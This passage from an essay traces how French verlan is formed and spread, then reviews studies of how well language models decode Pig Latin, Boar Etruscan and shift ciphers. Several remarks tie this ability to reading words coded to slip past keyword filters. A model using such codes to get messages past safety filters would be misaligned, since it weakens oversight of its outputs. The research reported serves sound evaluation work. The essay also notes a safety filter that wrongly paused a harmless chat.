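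A one-syllable word has nothing to swap, so speakers usually first add the vowel "eu", which sounds roughly like the "u" in "fur". They then swap the two syllables and often drop the end of the result. Masaryk University's *Les procédés d'élaboration de l'argot*, a set of course slides, divides the procedure into four steps: adding or removing a final vowel, splitting the word, swapping the parts and shortening the result. The table spells the intermediate forms roughly as they sound.

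| Word | Vowel added | Parts swapped | End cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| femme (woman) | fameu | meufa | meuf |
| mec (guy) | mékeu | keumé | keum |
| flic (cop) | flikeu | keufli | keuf |
| cher (expensive) | chèreu | reuché | reuch |

Speakers sometimes skip the last step. "Rap" becomes "peura" and stays that way, and "keumé" exists alongside "keum". Other words lose a vowel before the swap. "Énervé" ("annoyed") becomes "énerv", and moving the "v" to the front gives "vénère". "Arabe" ("Arab") drops its first vowel and gains an "eu" to become "rabeu". The swap turns this into "beura", which is then shortened to "beur".

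If a short word ends in a vowel sound, speakers put that sound first, so "fou" ("crazy") becomes "ouf" and "moi" ("me") becomes "oim". Longer words keep their syllables intact, which sets verlan apart from English back slang. Valdman points out that reversing "femme" sound by sound would give "maf".

### Running the rule backwards

"Tromé" is easy to decode. Moving "mé" back to the front gives the exact spelling of "métro", so a program could decode it as well as a listener if it knew where to split the word. "Céfran" is harder for a program because swapping its syllables gives "francé". A French speaker would immediately hear "français", but a keyword filter would not find a match. "Verlan" itself has the same problem, since it turns back into "lanver" rather than "l'envers".

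Verlan may also change a word's vowels. In *Mid-vowel alternation in Parisian French*, Mazet examined 248 verlan words containing vowels such as "é", "eu" and "o". Mazet grew up using verlan in a Paris banlieue and checked the list with three other native users, aged 22, 26 and 28. In 135 of the words, at least one vowel differed from the ordinary French word, and most of the differences were regular. For example, "jeter" ("throw") ends in an "é" sound, but its verlan form "tèj" has an "è" because a consonant now closes the syllable. The panel of four was small, though its members agreed on nearly everything.

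Reversing "meuf" doesn't recover "femme", because speakers dropped the "a", the only vowel sound in "femme", when they shortened "meufa" to "meuf". Applying the rule to "meuf" means adding a vowel to get "meufeu" and swapping the parts to get "feumeu", a real verlan word that keeps only the "f" and "m" of "femme". "Fume" ("smokes") would also become "meuf" by the same steps, much as "ink" and "wink" can share a Pig Latin form.

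| Ordinary word | Verlan | Verlan reversed again |
|---|---|---|
| métro | tromé | métro |
| français | céfran | francé |
| mec | keumé | mékeu |
| mec | keum | meukeu |
| femme | meuf | feumeu |

Mazet's list includes real collisions of this kind. "Sec" ("dry" or "thin") and "sac" ("bag") have both become "keuss". The list also has 21 words with two accepted verlan forms, such as "photo", which gives "tofo" or "tof". "Quartier" ("neighbourhood") gives the expected "tiéquar" but also "tieks", which no simple rule predicts. Spelling occasionally affects the verlan form too. The "z" in "nez" ("nose") is silent, but it is pronounced in the verlan word "zen".

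Verlan is reversible, at least by ear, as long as speakers leave the syllables whole. "Keumé", from "mec", still contains every sound of the original, so swapping the syllables and dropping the added vowel recovers it. The shorter form "keum" has lost the "é", which swapping can't restore. Short forms such as "meuf", "keuf" and "reuch" are stock vocabulary that listeners have to learn by heart or guess from context.

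A listener who recovers the right word may still misunderstand it, because some verlan words have changed meaning. For *Teuf Love*, Westphal interviewed rappers and other Parisians in the summer of 2012. One of her examples is "chanmé", from "méchant" ("mean" or "nasty"), which is now used as praise. A singer told her that "vénère" was much stronger than "énervé". Quaresima (2020) explains in *Reverse speaking?* that "ouf" has moved from "crazy" towards "awesome". "Chanmé" and "ouf" are perhaps better described as new French words derived from old ones.

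### Coding one word and leaving the rest

Verlan speakers usually code one or two important words and leave the rest of the sentence in everyday French. According to Mazet, they never code a whole sentence. In Westphal's example "c'est une teuf" ("it's a party"), only "teuf", from "fête", is in verlan. As with back slang, the uncoded words help an outsider, since "c'est une" shows that a noun is coming.

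Nearly every word of Jacques Dutronc's 1971 song "J'avais la vellecer qui zaifeu des gueva" ("My brain was making waves") is in verlan. Goudaillier (2021), in *Utilisation du verlan dans la chanson française*, calls this a regrettable error, because speakers who coded everything would be hard to understand. Many of the song's words, such as "yeutibasse" for the Bastille, seem to have been used only by Dutronc and his lyricist. By contrast, Goudaillier counts twelve verlan words in Kerredine Soltani's 2013 song "Le verlan", all of them in established use.

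Goudaillier also faults Dutronc for using "resoi" to mean "soir" ("evening"), since it is verlan for "soirée" ("evening" or "party"). But the usual steps for a one-syllable word would turn "soir" into "reusoi", which sounds much the same. Goudaillier's objection is based on what speakers actually say, so it holds even if Dutronc applied the rule correctly. Mazet likewise observes that other users accept new words only from members of the group.

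Quaresima quotes the linguist Alena Podhorná-Polická, who found that young people seem to learn verlan words in batches without paying much attention to how they are formed. She adds that a young immigrant may know the verlan word better than the French one. Quaresima thinks that common words probably have their own entry in a speaker's memory, as "cat" does for an English speaker, but leaves open whether people store rarer words or work them out each time. Mazet can coin words that other users accept, so some speakers evidently know the rule as well as a stock of words, as the sharper costermongers did.

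The words that speakers choose to code give some idea of what verlan is for. According to *Backward Runs French. Reels the Mind*, a New York Times article (Stille, 2002), Jean-Luc Azra and Véronique Cheneau documented about 350 terms. Many concerned illegal activities such as theft and drugs, race and national origin, or taboo subjects such as sex, but some were for everyday things in the street and the métro. Quaresima describes the coded words as risky ones that speakers have to hide in public, which fits the terms for theft but doesn't explain why speakers would disguise the everyday ones.

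In *Jeux de langage et théorie phonologique* (1994), Azra and Cheneau used verlan to test theories about how French syllables are built, since the way people take words apart shows where they think the parts divide. Mazet's study of vowels belongs to the same line of research, as does the earlier work of Bachmann and Basier, whom Mazet cites for the point that speakers follow a specific set of rules. The precision of these rules is easy to miss because verlan's users often say it has none. One singer, for example, told Westphal that everyone did what they wanted with words.

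### How verlan became public

The crime novelist Auguste Le Breton predicted that verlan would not last. In a dictionary of criminal slang first published in 1960, which Goudaillier quotes, he wrote that crooks had given away the secret of their argot by wanting to mix with everybody, and that verlan had appeared during the German occupation as a remedy. He considered it useful mainly for amusement, although a well-placed word could restore some of the old mystery.

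Le Breton was wrong about the future and probably about the date too, since the convict's "Lontou" is from 1842. But his examples show how criminals could combine verlan with existing slang. "Draupère" comes from "perdreau" ("partridge"), which was already slang for a policeman. An outsider who swapped the syllables back would still need to know the slang to understand it.

The young people who revived verlan in the banlieues were often the children of North African immigrants. Natalie Lefkowitz, who published one of the first major studies of verlan in 1991, told Stille that many of them had been born in France and spoke no Arabic but did not feel part of French society. Meredith Doran, another linguist Stille interviewed, said verlan gave them a language and an identity of their own.

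Verlan soon spread beyond the housing estates. The singer Renaud had already had a hit in 1977 with "Laisse béton", from "laisse tomber" ("drop it"). In 1984 Dee Nasty made the first French rap record, which has three verlan words in one verse, including "keum". Goudaillier regards rappers as one of the main channels for this spread. The comedy *Les Ripoux* took its title from "pourri" ("rotten"), and "ripou" became a common word for a corrupt policeman.

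Verlan could still confuse outsiders. When *La Haine*, a film about three friends from a housing estate, came out in 1995 with much of its dialogue in verlan, some viewers found parts of it incomprehensible. *Argot commun des jeunes et français contemporain des cités*, by Fievet and Podhorna-Policka, compares the language of three films about the estates, from 1995, 2000 and 2006. Bertucci lists popular guides to suburban slang from 1996, including *La Teci à Panam*, in which "teci" is verlan for "cité" ("housing estate").

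By then even President François Mitterrand knew some verlan. When a television interviewer asked whether he knew "chébran", from "branché" ("trendy"), he said he did, but that it was already out of date and one should say "câblé". The dictionary *Le Petit Robert* began to include verlan words, and one of its editors, Alain Rey, told Stille that many had become so common that people no longer thought of them as verlan. The Académie française kept them out of its dictionary.

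Valdman suspected that outsiders learned only a few verlan words, such as "chébran", "beur", "meuf" and "keuf", and that the people who invented them always found them stale by the time everyone understood them. This is plausible for "chébran", but "meuf" and "keuf" are weaker examples. Users in their twenties still accepted both when Mazet checked some two decades later, so a word can stay in use after it loses its secrecy.

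### From "beur" to "rebeu"

Speakers have reversed some well-known verlan words a second time. They added a vowel to "beur" and swapped the parts again to get "reubeu", usually spelled "rebeu". "Meuf" became "feumeu" and "keuf" became "feukeu". Once "renoi", from "noir" ("black"), had become familiar, they instead borrowed the English word "black" and turned it into "kebla".

One explanation for recoding is that it restores a word's lost secrecy. Mazet describes native users as staying ahead of the mainstream, and reports that they recoded "beur" and replaced "renoi" after outsiders adopted those words. Valdman says that recoding lets young people in the estates keep their distance from middle-class imitators. Verlan as a whole also seems to have become harder to follow. Mela's *Verlan 2000* (1997) analysed a corpus covering ten years and found that the coding had grown more complex and that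 several versions of a word might coexist.

Yet recoding a word may not hide it any better, because the second swap tends to undo the first. "Arabe" has an "r" followed by a "b". "Beur" reverses them, and "rebeu" restores their order with different vowels. The effect is even clearer with "déguisé" ("in disguise"), which came to refer to the police. It became "kisdé" and then "dékis", which is close to the original. Somebody who had never heard either form might find "dékis" easier to guess, though it might confuse somebody who had memorised "kisdé".

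The history of "beur" also suggests that secrecy was not the main concern. Young French people of North African descent openly called themselves "beurs", and for a time they had a station called Radio Beur. When France won the football World Cup in 1998, newspapers and television took up the slogan "black-blanc-beur" ("black, white, Arab") to celebrate the team's diversity. By 2002 Leyla Habane, a Moroccan-French student, told Stille that she found "beur" offensive. Stille thought this was perhaps because most French people had adopted it. Her complaint seems to have been about ownership rather than lost secrecy. She said people in the banlieues disliked seeing others use their language: "now they want to take this from us, too."

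Recoding seems to be more about marking group membership than keeping secrets. Valdman printed the recoded words "reubeu" ("Arab") and "feumeu" ("woman") in a journal for French teachers in 2000, and Mazet's panel still accepted both. Publication would have made them useless as secret words, but they could still mark membership as long as outsiders did not use them. The meanings of recoded words are weaker evidence. If secrecy were the main purpose, one would expect speakers to recode the words they most needed to hide. Of the four recoded words Mazet lists, those meaning "cop" and "disguised" or "police" fit that expectation, while those meaning "Arab" and "woman" do not. However, four words are too few to settle the matter, especially as Mazet chose them for their vowels.

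On the whole, identity explains recoding better than secrecy does, though the two motives are hard to separate. Difficult words mark group membership well because outsiders get them wrong. Mela, whom Stille quotes in translation, thought verlan had begun as a secret language for talking about illicit activities and could still serve as one. But she thought its "principal function" by then was to express both difference from French society and attachment to it.

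Verlan may also exclude outsiders unintentionally. A Paris DJ told Westphal that the verlan for "manger" ("eat") had changed from "géman" to "gem" to "gemgem" within a few years. Speakers have no reason to hide that they are eating, but an outsider who had learned only "géman" would not understand "gemgem".

### What outsiders understood

Stewart (2010) writes in *A sociolinguistic study of Verlan in the town of Oyonnax, France* that verlan quickly became notorious as a way of hiding crime from the police. This reputation doesn't show that the police failed to understand it. While working as a language assistant at a high school in Oyonnax, a small town in eastern France, Stewart heard verlan from almost all her students, whatever their background. She then used questionnaires and recordings to find out who spoke it and why. If nearly everyone in a provincial school spoke some verlan, a local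 police officer would have had plenty of chances to learn it.

The evidence about teachers is slightly better. Two years after *La Haine*, Seux (1997) reported in *Une parlure argotique de collégiens* that most teachers at a junior high school in Chambon-Feugerolles, near Saint-Étienne, did not know that their pupils used neighbourhood slang. But the pupils used it among themselves, so the teachers may not have heard it. Most of the vocabulary was common to young people across France, and the pupils' own inventions did not last long. An interested teacher could have found many of the words in the popular guides.

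Mazet, citing earlier research by Mela and others, says that French speakers who don't use verlan struggle to understand it. Their difficulty probably depends on the word. Very few of them today would have trouble with "meuf", but most would have trouble with "dékis".

Rappers now explain such words to the public. *Vers une analyse sociolexicologique du Lexique de la Street* (Gensane, Mudrochová and Napieralski, 2026) studied 22 short videos by the media company Konbini in which rappers define slang from their own songs. The rappers were aged 22 to 45, with an average age of 32, so verlan can no longer be seen as just an adolescent habit. One of them, Capitaine Roshi, explained another word code, used in Saint-Denis, north of Paris, in which speakers split a word and add a "g" syllable to each part. He also told viewers how to decode it, as the editors of the *Gazette de Java* had done for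 javanais.

Gensane and colleagues found that verlan was still producing words, including "vesqui" from "esquiver" ("dodge"), but it made up a small part of the vocabulary. Of the 465 entries, 105 were identified borrowings, mostly from Arabic, Romani and English. Twelve were abbreviations read letter by letter, and verlan was only slightly more common than these. Journalists chose the words, so these figures are weak evidence of how often people use verlan in conversation. Still, anyone trying to follow the rappers would understand more with a dictionary than with the verlan rule. The dictionary would also need several spellings, since one verlan word in the videos appeared as both "kébar" and "quebar".

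Several rappers also gave the local words for warning that the police were coming: "bebop" in the north, "artena" in Paris and "ara" in Marseille. Soso Maness, who comes from Marseille, was surprised to hear "ara" in a Paris suburb. If the word has spread that far among young people, the police surely know it too, but it still works as a warning, as the costermongers' "Cool the esclop" did.

Maness joked that people from Marseille understood nothing of Parisian slang, but slang varies even within the Paris region. The rapper Denzo explained that "scalap" means a wad of cash of no particular size in Paris, but exactly 500 euros in Grigny, a suburb to the south. The word is probably a scrambled form of "Pascal", the old nickname for the 500-franc note, which carried the philosopher's portrait. A listener who decoded it would still need to know where the speaker came from to tell whether it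 meant 500 euros.

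## Pig Latin and Boar Etruscan in tests of language models

*NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021), published about a year before ChatGPT appeared, collected 117 programs that alter text, so that other researchers could check whether their software still worked on the altered version. One program turns English into Pig Latin. According to its description, people can decipher the result fairly easily, but a language model will find it difficult because it is completely unlike the text those models usually learn from.

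The description gives no measurements for either claim. The claim about people is plausible for a reader who knows the rule and has time, but less so for a child listening at the dinner table. The claim about models made sense in 2021. Dhole and colleagues tested many of the programs on versions of BERT and RoBERTa, earlier language models that sorted text into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. These models produced labels rather than translations, so a wrong label showed that the altered text had confused the model, but not how much of the text the model could read.

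By 2023 researchers could ask a language model for a translation. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on translating sentences into and out of Pig Latin. "Autoregression" means predicting the next word from the words before it, and the "embers" are the traces that this training leaves in everything else a model does. A person who understands Pig Latin could switch to a different ending without much trouble. McCoy and colleagues predicted that a language model would do better with the ending that was most common in its training text, even if the other ending was no harder.

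### A twin that nobody speaks

Boar Etruscan was invented to test this prediction with a code as simple as Pig Latin but absent from web text. It moves the same consonants as Pig Latin but adds "-uv" instead of "-ay", so "market" becomes "arketmuv".

McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from articles published by the news site Global Voices in June 2023, recent enough that the models had probably never seen them. They avoided words whose spelling does not match their first sound, such as "hour". Pig Latin is mainly a spoken code, and a writer could reasonably turn "hour" into "ouray", "ourhay" or "houray". The test therefore used slightly more regular Pig Latin than people type.

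Each Pig Latin prompt described it as a secret way of talking, stated the rule and gave one example, in which "the frogs aren't noisy" becomes "ethay ogsfray aren'tay oisynay". The model then had to translate a new sentence, and its answer counted as correct only if every word was right. Some Pig Latin words can be decoded in more than one way ("identstray" could be "tridents" or "strident"), so McCoy and colleagues accepted any valid solution when the model was decoding.

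GPT-4 correctly translated 39 of the 100 sentences into Pig Latin, but only 13 into Boar Etruscan. GPT-3.5 also did significantly better with Pig Latin. The advantage remained after McCoy and colleagues controlled for length, number of tokens and the probability an older model assigned to the text. So the gap does not seem to be only because "-uv" splits into more awkward tokens.

These scores may understate GPT-4's ability. McCoy and colleagues asked for the answer straight away, although they knew that models often do better when they work step by step. That was fair for comparing two codes, but GPT-4 may have been able to score higher than 39 per cent. The marking was also strict, because one wrong word made the whole sentence wrong. The sentences had about 15 words each, since they averaged 88.1 characters in English and 118.3 in Pig Latin, which adds exactly two letters to each word.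 If a model gets each word right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a 15-word sentence right with probability *p*¹⁵. A score of 39 per cent then corresponds to about 94 per cent of words, and 13 per cent to about 87 per cent. Real mistakes are not independent, because some words are harder than others, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that many of the failed answers may have been close.

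### Four endings and their frequency on the web

Pig Latin speakers disagree about words that begin with a vowel. All the main variants turn "market" into "arketmay", but "apple" may take any of several endings. McCoy and colleagues used this disagreement for a finer test. They did not have access to OpenAI's training text, so they searched two large collections of web and other text, the Pile and C4, for passages that mention Pig Latin and show which ending the writer uses. They also included in the test an ending they never found, "-say".

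| Ending after a vowel | "Apple" | Mentions in the Pile | Mentions in C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| -way | appleway | 68 | 32 |
| -ay | appleay | 46 | 22 |
| -yay | appleyay | 26 | 12 |
| -hay | applehay | 8 | 9 |
| -say | applesay | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4's encoding score for the four endings in real use rose with the number of mentions, from 0.23 for the rarest ending to 0.42 for the most common. This is a large difference for codes that treat most words identically.

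When asked to put "in times of crisis, art should be pragmatic" into Pig Latin with "-yay" as the ending for words that begin with a vowel, GPT-4 used "-ay" instead, writing "inay", "ofay" and "artay". Yet it got "ofsay" and "artsay" right when the ending was "-say", which was presumably new to it. It also failed on "pragmatic" with every ending, usually by moving only the "p" and writing "ragmaticpay" instead of "agmaticpray". The choice of ending doesn't affect that word, so an unfamiliar ending can't explain the mistake. GPT-4 evidently also had trouble with words that begin with consonant clusters.

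The link with frequency is convincing as a pattern but rests on small counts. The Pile contained only 148 usable mentions, and some of these may not include a translated sentence that a model could learn from. Web text is also an imperfect guide to speech. McCoy and colleagues note that a 2003 survey of speakers found "-ay" more common than "-way", the opposite of their own counts.

### Why decoding was easier

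GPT-4 decoded 83 per cent of the news sentences from Pig Latin into English, more than twice its score for encoding. A model needs this ability to understand a message coded to pass a keyword filter. Familiarity with the code mattered less for decoding than for encoding. Both models decoded Pig Latin better than Boar Etruscan, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4. The differences in decoding among the five Pig Latin endings were small enough to be due to chance.

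McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending may be easier than producing one. To decode "applehay", a model only has to drop the last three letters, which leaves the original word intact. To encode "apple" with "-hay", it has to keep writing an ending it has rarely seen, without reverting to the usual one.

Decoding also ends in ordinary English, which a language model produces all the time, while encoding ends in strings such as "agmaticpray". To test how much this mattered, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode sentences that were increasingly unlikely in English. They first replaced some words in the news sentences with grammatical but improbable ones, then shuffled the result, leaving only the first and last words in place. In one example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" becomes "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle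 of dogs a yet climbing own?"

GPT-4's decoding score fell from 83 to 28 per cent on the shuffled sentences, although the code was the same and the two sets of sentences matched in average length and number of tokens. A program that reversed the rule would have done equally well on both sets, except on words with more than one solution. The table compares this result with the others, using the same rough conversion from sentences to words as before.

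| GPT-4's task | Whole sentences correct | Words correct, if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|
| English into Pig Latin | 39% | 94% |
| English into Boar Etruscan | 13% | 87% |
| Pig Latin into English, news sentences | 83% | 99% |
| Pig Latin into English, shuffled sentences | 28% | 92% |

One of GPT-4's mistakes shows how a likely word can displace the right one. The coded sentence began "etyay ithway ustray" ("yet with rust"), but GPT-4 wrote "yet with trust". "Trust" would have been "usttray", with a second "t". GPT-4 decoded the rest of the sentence correctly.

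McCoy and colleagues explain such mistakes with Bayes' rule, a formula for weighing evidence against prior expectation:

P(English | code) ∝ P(code | English) × P(English)

The left side is the probability that a particular English sentence is the right solution, given the coded text. It is proportional to how well the sentence fits the code multiplied by how likely the sentence is in English. Suppose a model has learned the rule well but not perfectly, and treats "ustray" as 20 times more likely to be produced by "rust" than by "trust". If it also treats "trust" as 50 times more likely than "rust" after "yet with", then "trust" is the more probable answer by 50 to 20. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would give "trust" no chance of producing "ustray", so it would reject "trust" however likely that word was after "yet with". McCoy and colleagues claim only that GPT-4's mistakes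 are the kind one would expect from a system that did this calculation, not that GPT-4 actually does it.

The same bias helps when the code is ambiguous, as with "inkway", which could mean "ink" or "wink", because the likelier word is usually right. Most conversation consists of fairly likely sentences, so the score of 83 per cent is a better guide to everyday Pig Latin than the 28 per cent. A model is more likely to misread an unexpected word, and a person with something to hide might well use one.

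The experiment was harder than everyday use in another respect. McCoy and colleagues coded every word, even "the" and "of", whereas the costermongers left most of their talk in plain English and verlan speakers usually code only a word or two. A model given fourteen English words and one coded word has much more context than GPT-4 had and would probably do better, although the experiment did not test such mixed sentences.

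### How a model can read "arketmay"

Pig Latin rearranges individual letters, which language models don't see directly because they read text as tokens. It also splits into more tokens than plain English. The news sentences averaged 17.6 tokens in English and 40.8 in Pig Latin, although the Pig Latin had only about a third more characters. Each token therefore covered about five characters of English but about three of Pig Latin.

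To put the pieces back together, a model must be able to spell them. McCoy and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 common words, each a single token. GPT-4 got 99.9 per cent right, misspelling only "backend", with an "e" in place of the "a". GPT-3.5 scored 99.8 per cent, leaving aside answers whose only fault was hyphens instead of spaces between the letters. Both models had evidently learned which letters their tokens contain, even though they don't receive the letters of an ordinary word separately.

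But listing the letters of a word is easier than working with them. *CharBench* (2025) tested leading models on tasks such as counting the letters in a word or finding a letter's position, and average accuracy was only 43.6 or 32.3 per cent on some tasks. Near-perfect spelling in the earlier test therefore doesn't prove that a model can move an "m" from one end of a word to the other. Models also had more trouble finding a letter's position when the letter was inside a long token. This may be another reason decoding is easier than encoding. The "m" in "arketmay" is probably in a short token near the end, whereas a model has to take apart a single long token to encode "market". Neither study tested this explanation.

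How well a model spells also depends on its size. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) used four models with about 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, because smaller models of around 3 billion had spelled too inaccurately in preliminary trials. A small model might therefore fail on Pig Latin that a larger one reads easily.

Besides spelling, a model needs some knowledge of the code. Dhole and colleagues were right that a Pig Latin sentence looks unlike nearly all other text, but they gave too little weight to the web pages that explain the rule and show examples. A few dozen such pages are a tiny part of a training collection, yet GPT-4 did better with the endings they mention most. Instructions alone do not always make up for unfamiliarity. In *Rashid* (2026), models could not undo an arbitrary substitution of letters even with step-by-step directions.

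Finally, the rest of the sentence helps a model decode the word. In "she bought fish at the arketmay", the earlier words and the letters of the coded word both point to "market", and either clue can make up for some weakness in the other.

This account goes somewhat beyond the evidence. McCoy and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could spell, that it did better with a familiar code than an unfamiliar one, and that it decoded likely sentences better than unlikely ones. They inferred that examples in the training text gave Pig Latin its advantage. The inference is good because Boar Etruscan differs from Pig Latin in only two letters and is no more complicated, but nobody retrained GPT-4 without those examples to see whether the advantage disappeared. How GPT-4 got from "arketmay" to "market" is much less certain. It may have run the rule backwards, recalled coded words it had seen before, or relied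 mainly on context.

GPT-4 seems to have combined a rule with memory, like the London boy who could reverse "hippopotamus" but also knew "doog" by heart. It put 13 sentences into Boar Etruscan, which it could not have done if it had only memorised Pig Latin words. But a program that had mastered the rule would have scored the same with "-uv" as with "-ay", and GPT-4 did not.

GPT-4 also put shuffled sentences into Pig Latin about as well as ordinary ones, whereas a model that relied on stored examples should have found ordinary English easier. This result doesn't rule out memorization, because the shuffled sentences consisted largely of everyday words, and GPT-4 could have known many of them in coded form. Comparing common words with rare ones would have tested memorization better.

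### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to work through a problem by writing out a hidden chain of thought before answering. This helps with Pig Latin because o1 can split up a word and check the pieces first, whereas GPT-4 had to begin its translation at once. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of their tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

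With o1, the gap between Pig Latin and Boar Etruscan largely closed. When encoding, o1 did about as well with the invented ending as with the familiar one, and its hidden reasoning was almost the same length for both. McCoy and colleagues cautioned that a test on which a model does very well may be too easy to show a difference. When they made two other tasks harder, o1 again did better on the familiar versions. They did not make the Pig Latin task harder, so o1 may still have had a slight advantage with "-ay" that the test missed.

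Like the earlier models, o1 decoded Pig Latin more accurately when the answer was a probable English sentence, and it tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable. McCoy and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A model that still writes by prediction may favour likely wording while it reasons, or it may choose between several lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their conclusions sound. In either case, more reasoning makes mistakes like "trust" for "rust" less common but does not rule them out.

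All these scores come from older models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and even o1 is more than two years old. GPT-4 did worse on rot-13, a code that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, than on Pig Latin, and decoded only about half of the likely sentences in rot-13. *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026) reports an informal test from April 2026 in which even quick models that do little reasoning understood a short rot-13 message, apparently without an explanation of the rule. One message is limited evidence, but the leading models of late 2026 would probably have little difficulty with an ordinary sentence in Pig Latin, which is closer to English and which GPT-4 could usually decode three years earlier.

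### Recognising a code without an explanation

In the Pig Latin experiments, every request named the code, stated its rule and included a translated example. The scores therefore measure how well a model follows instructions. They are only indirect evidence of how a model would handle "arketmay" in a conversation without being told that it is in code.

A whole sentence in Pig Latin should be easy to recognise, because every word ends in "-ay". A single coded word is less obvious, especially if it is also an English word. In "please take out the ashtray", the last word could mean a real ashtray or be Pig Latin for "trash". A model instructed to translate from Pig Latin would read it as "trash". Without that instruction, it could reasonably read the word as ordinary English, as Mayhew's policeman did with "Cool him".

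In a conversation, though, a model doesn't have to write out an exact translation. If somebody asks "what time does the arketmay open?", a sensible answer about opening hours shows that the model has read the word. A test closer to this would put a question in code and check whether the answer is right. In *CyrillicQA*, Thureck and Rüdian (2026) wrote questions of this kind by respelling English by ear, in Cyrillic letters or phonetic symbols, and paired a true answer with a false one. In one, the model has to choose what Darth Vader really says to Luke in *The Empire Strikes Back*: "No. I am your father" or the popular misquotation "Luke, I am your father".

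Unlike Pig Latin, verlan has no fixed ending to identify it, and speakers don't announce that they are using it. Reversing the rule would not help much with "meuf", because the vowel of "femme" is gone. A model would have to know the word already or guess it from the sentence. If the Pig Latin results carry over to French, models should read "meuf" and "keuf" easily, since films, songs and dictionaries have made them common in writing, but should have more trouble with rare or recent forms such as "dékis" and "gemgem". A French speaker who learned verlan from books would have similar difficulties. This is only a prediction, based on experiments with an English code that has a much simpler rule.

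## Reading damaged text and unfamiliar codes

GPT-4 could translate a few sentences into Boar Etruscan, a code it had not seen in training, but it did much better with Pig Latin. It is therefore unclear whether language models can read only codes from their training text or can also work out new ones. Shift ciphers are a good way to test this because there are 25 of them, all about equally simple, and only a few are well known.

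A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at "a" after "z". With a shift of one, "market" becomes "nbslfu". A reader who knows the shift can decode it by moving every letter back one place. This gives only one solution, unlike decoding "ashtray" from Pig Latin, so the reader doesn't need to know any English.

### Common and rare shifts

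In 2023 McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode 100 news sentences at every possible alphabet shift. Each request gave the size of the shift and a translated example.

| Shift | "Market" in code | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nbslfu | 0.82 |
| 2 | octmgv | 0.02 |
| 3 | pdunhw | 0.76 |
| 13 | znexrg | 0.51 |

GPT-4 scored below 0.03 at every shift except 1, 3 and 13. Familiarity explains this better than difficulty does, since anyone who can move letters back by one place and by three can also move them back by two. People use a shift of 1 to illustrate the idea, a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of 13 on message boards. These were also the three most common shifts in C4, one of the web collections that McCoy and colleagues had searched for Pig Latin. The match isn't perfect, since GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3 even though 13 is by far the most common in C4.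 OpenAI may have trained it on a different mix of text.

GPT-4's wrong answers could look convincing to a reader who didn't know the original. At a shift of eight, it decoded "But this time, there may also be another reason" as "Say what you, think and then be silent", which is good English apart from the misplaced comma.

### Writing out the steps

A model can avoid some of these mistakes by working through the letters before it answers. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) with a shift of six, GPT-4o listed what each letter stood for and then correctly decoded "muuj jkkjy hxotm pue" as "good deeds bring joy". When encoding, it skipped the list and wrote "muut jkkjy hxotm puze", which decodes to "goon deeds bring joty".

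The stray letter in "joty" comes just before the "y", the letter where a shift of six runs past "z" and has to start again at "a". *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a way of generating better instructions for models and found that the new instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. At a shift of ten, however, Llama 3.1 405B improved but GPT-4o got worse.

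*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) gave models one coded word at a time, such as "FDW" for "CAT", so that they had no surrounding sentence to help them. According to *Strategy-Induct*, the 2024 paper found that even the largest models did well at letter shifts of 1, 3 and 13 but less well at others.

The gap narrowed with o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues found that when the answer was a likely English sentence, o1 decoded a shift of 12 about as well as a shift of 13, though it wrote far more hidden reasoning for 12. With less likely sentences, it did worse at 12. As with Pig Latin, likely answers were easier. In the main shift-cipher test, o1's accuracy ranged from 92 per cent for the most likely sentences to 47 per cent for the least likely.

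Models of that generation mostly failed at more complicated ciphers. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) summarises CipherBank, a 2025 test of 18 models. The models solved 60 to 80 per cent of problems in simple ciphers such as rot-13, which shifts each letter by 13 places, and Atbash, which swaps "a" with "z", "b" with "y" and so on. Most scored under 2 per cent on the Vigenère cipher, in which the size of the shift changes from letter to letter.

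The evidence on newer models is informal. In Sweigart's test of April 2026, DeepSeek first guessed in its visible reasoning that the message was in rot-13, then converted it letter by letter and checked that the results were English words. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 never answered, because a safety filter paused the chat. This was a false positive, since the message was only a request to call the user Christopher.

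Sweigart tested only the best-known shift, not rare ones. But o1 could handle a shift of 12 in ordinary sentences two years ago, and a reasoning model that isn't given the shift can try all 25 and keep the result that makes sense. The strongest models of late 2026 can very probably read any shift cipher in everyday English.

### Filling gaps from the rest of the sentence

A shift cipher changes every letter without losing information, but damaged text has lost information that no rule can restore. In "We can have some t.. once the kettle is b..ling", each dot stands for a missing letter. "B..ling" could be "boiling", "bowling", "billing" or "bawling", but kettles boil, so "boiling" is by far the most likely. "T.." could be "tin", "top", "toy" or dozens of other words, but few of them fit after "have some", and the boiling kettle makes "tea" the likely choice. In "the baby is b..ling", the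 word is more likely to be "bawling".

The sentence is still readable if "kettle" is damaged too, because the damaged words help to identify each other. "K....e" is hard to guess alone, but something that boils before people have a drink beginning with "t" is probably a kettle.

Missing letters also change how a word splits into tokens, but this may matter less than expected. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that models given text one character at a time rebuild the words internally and then work with them.

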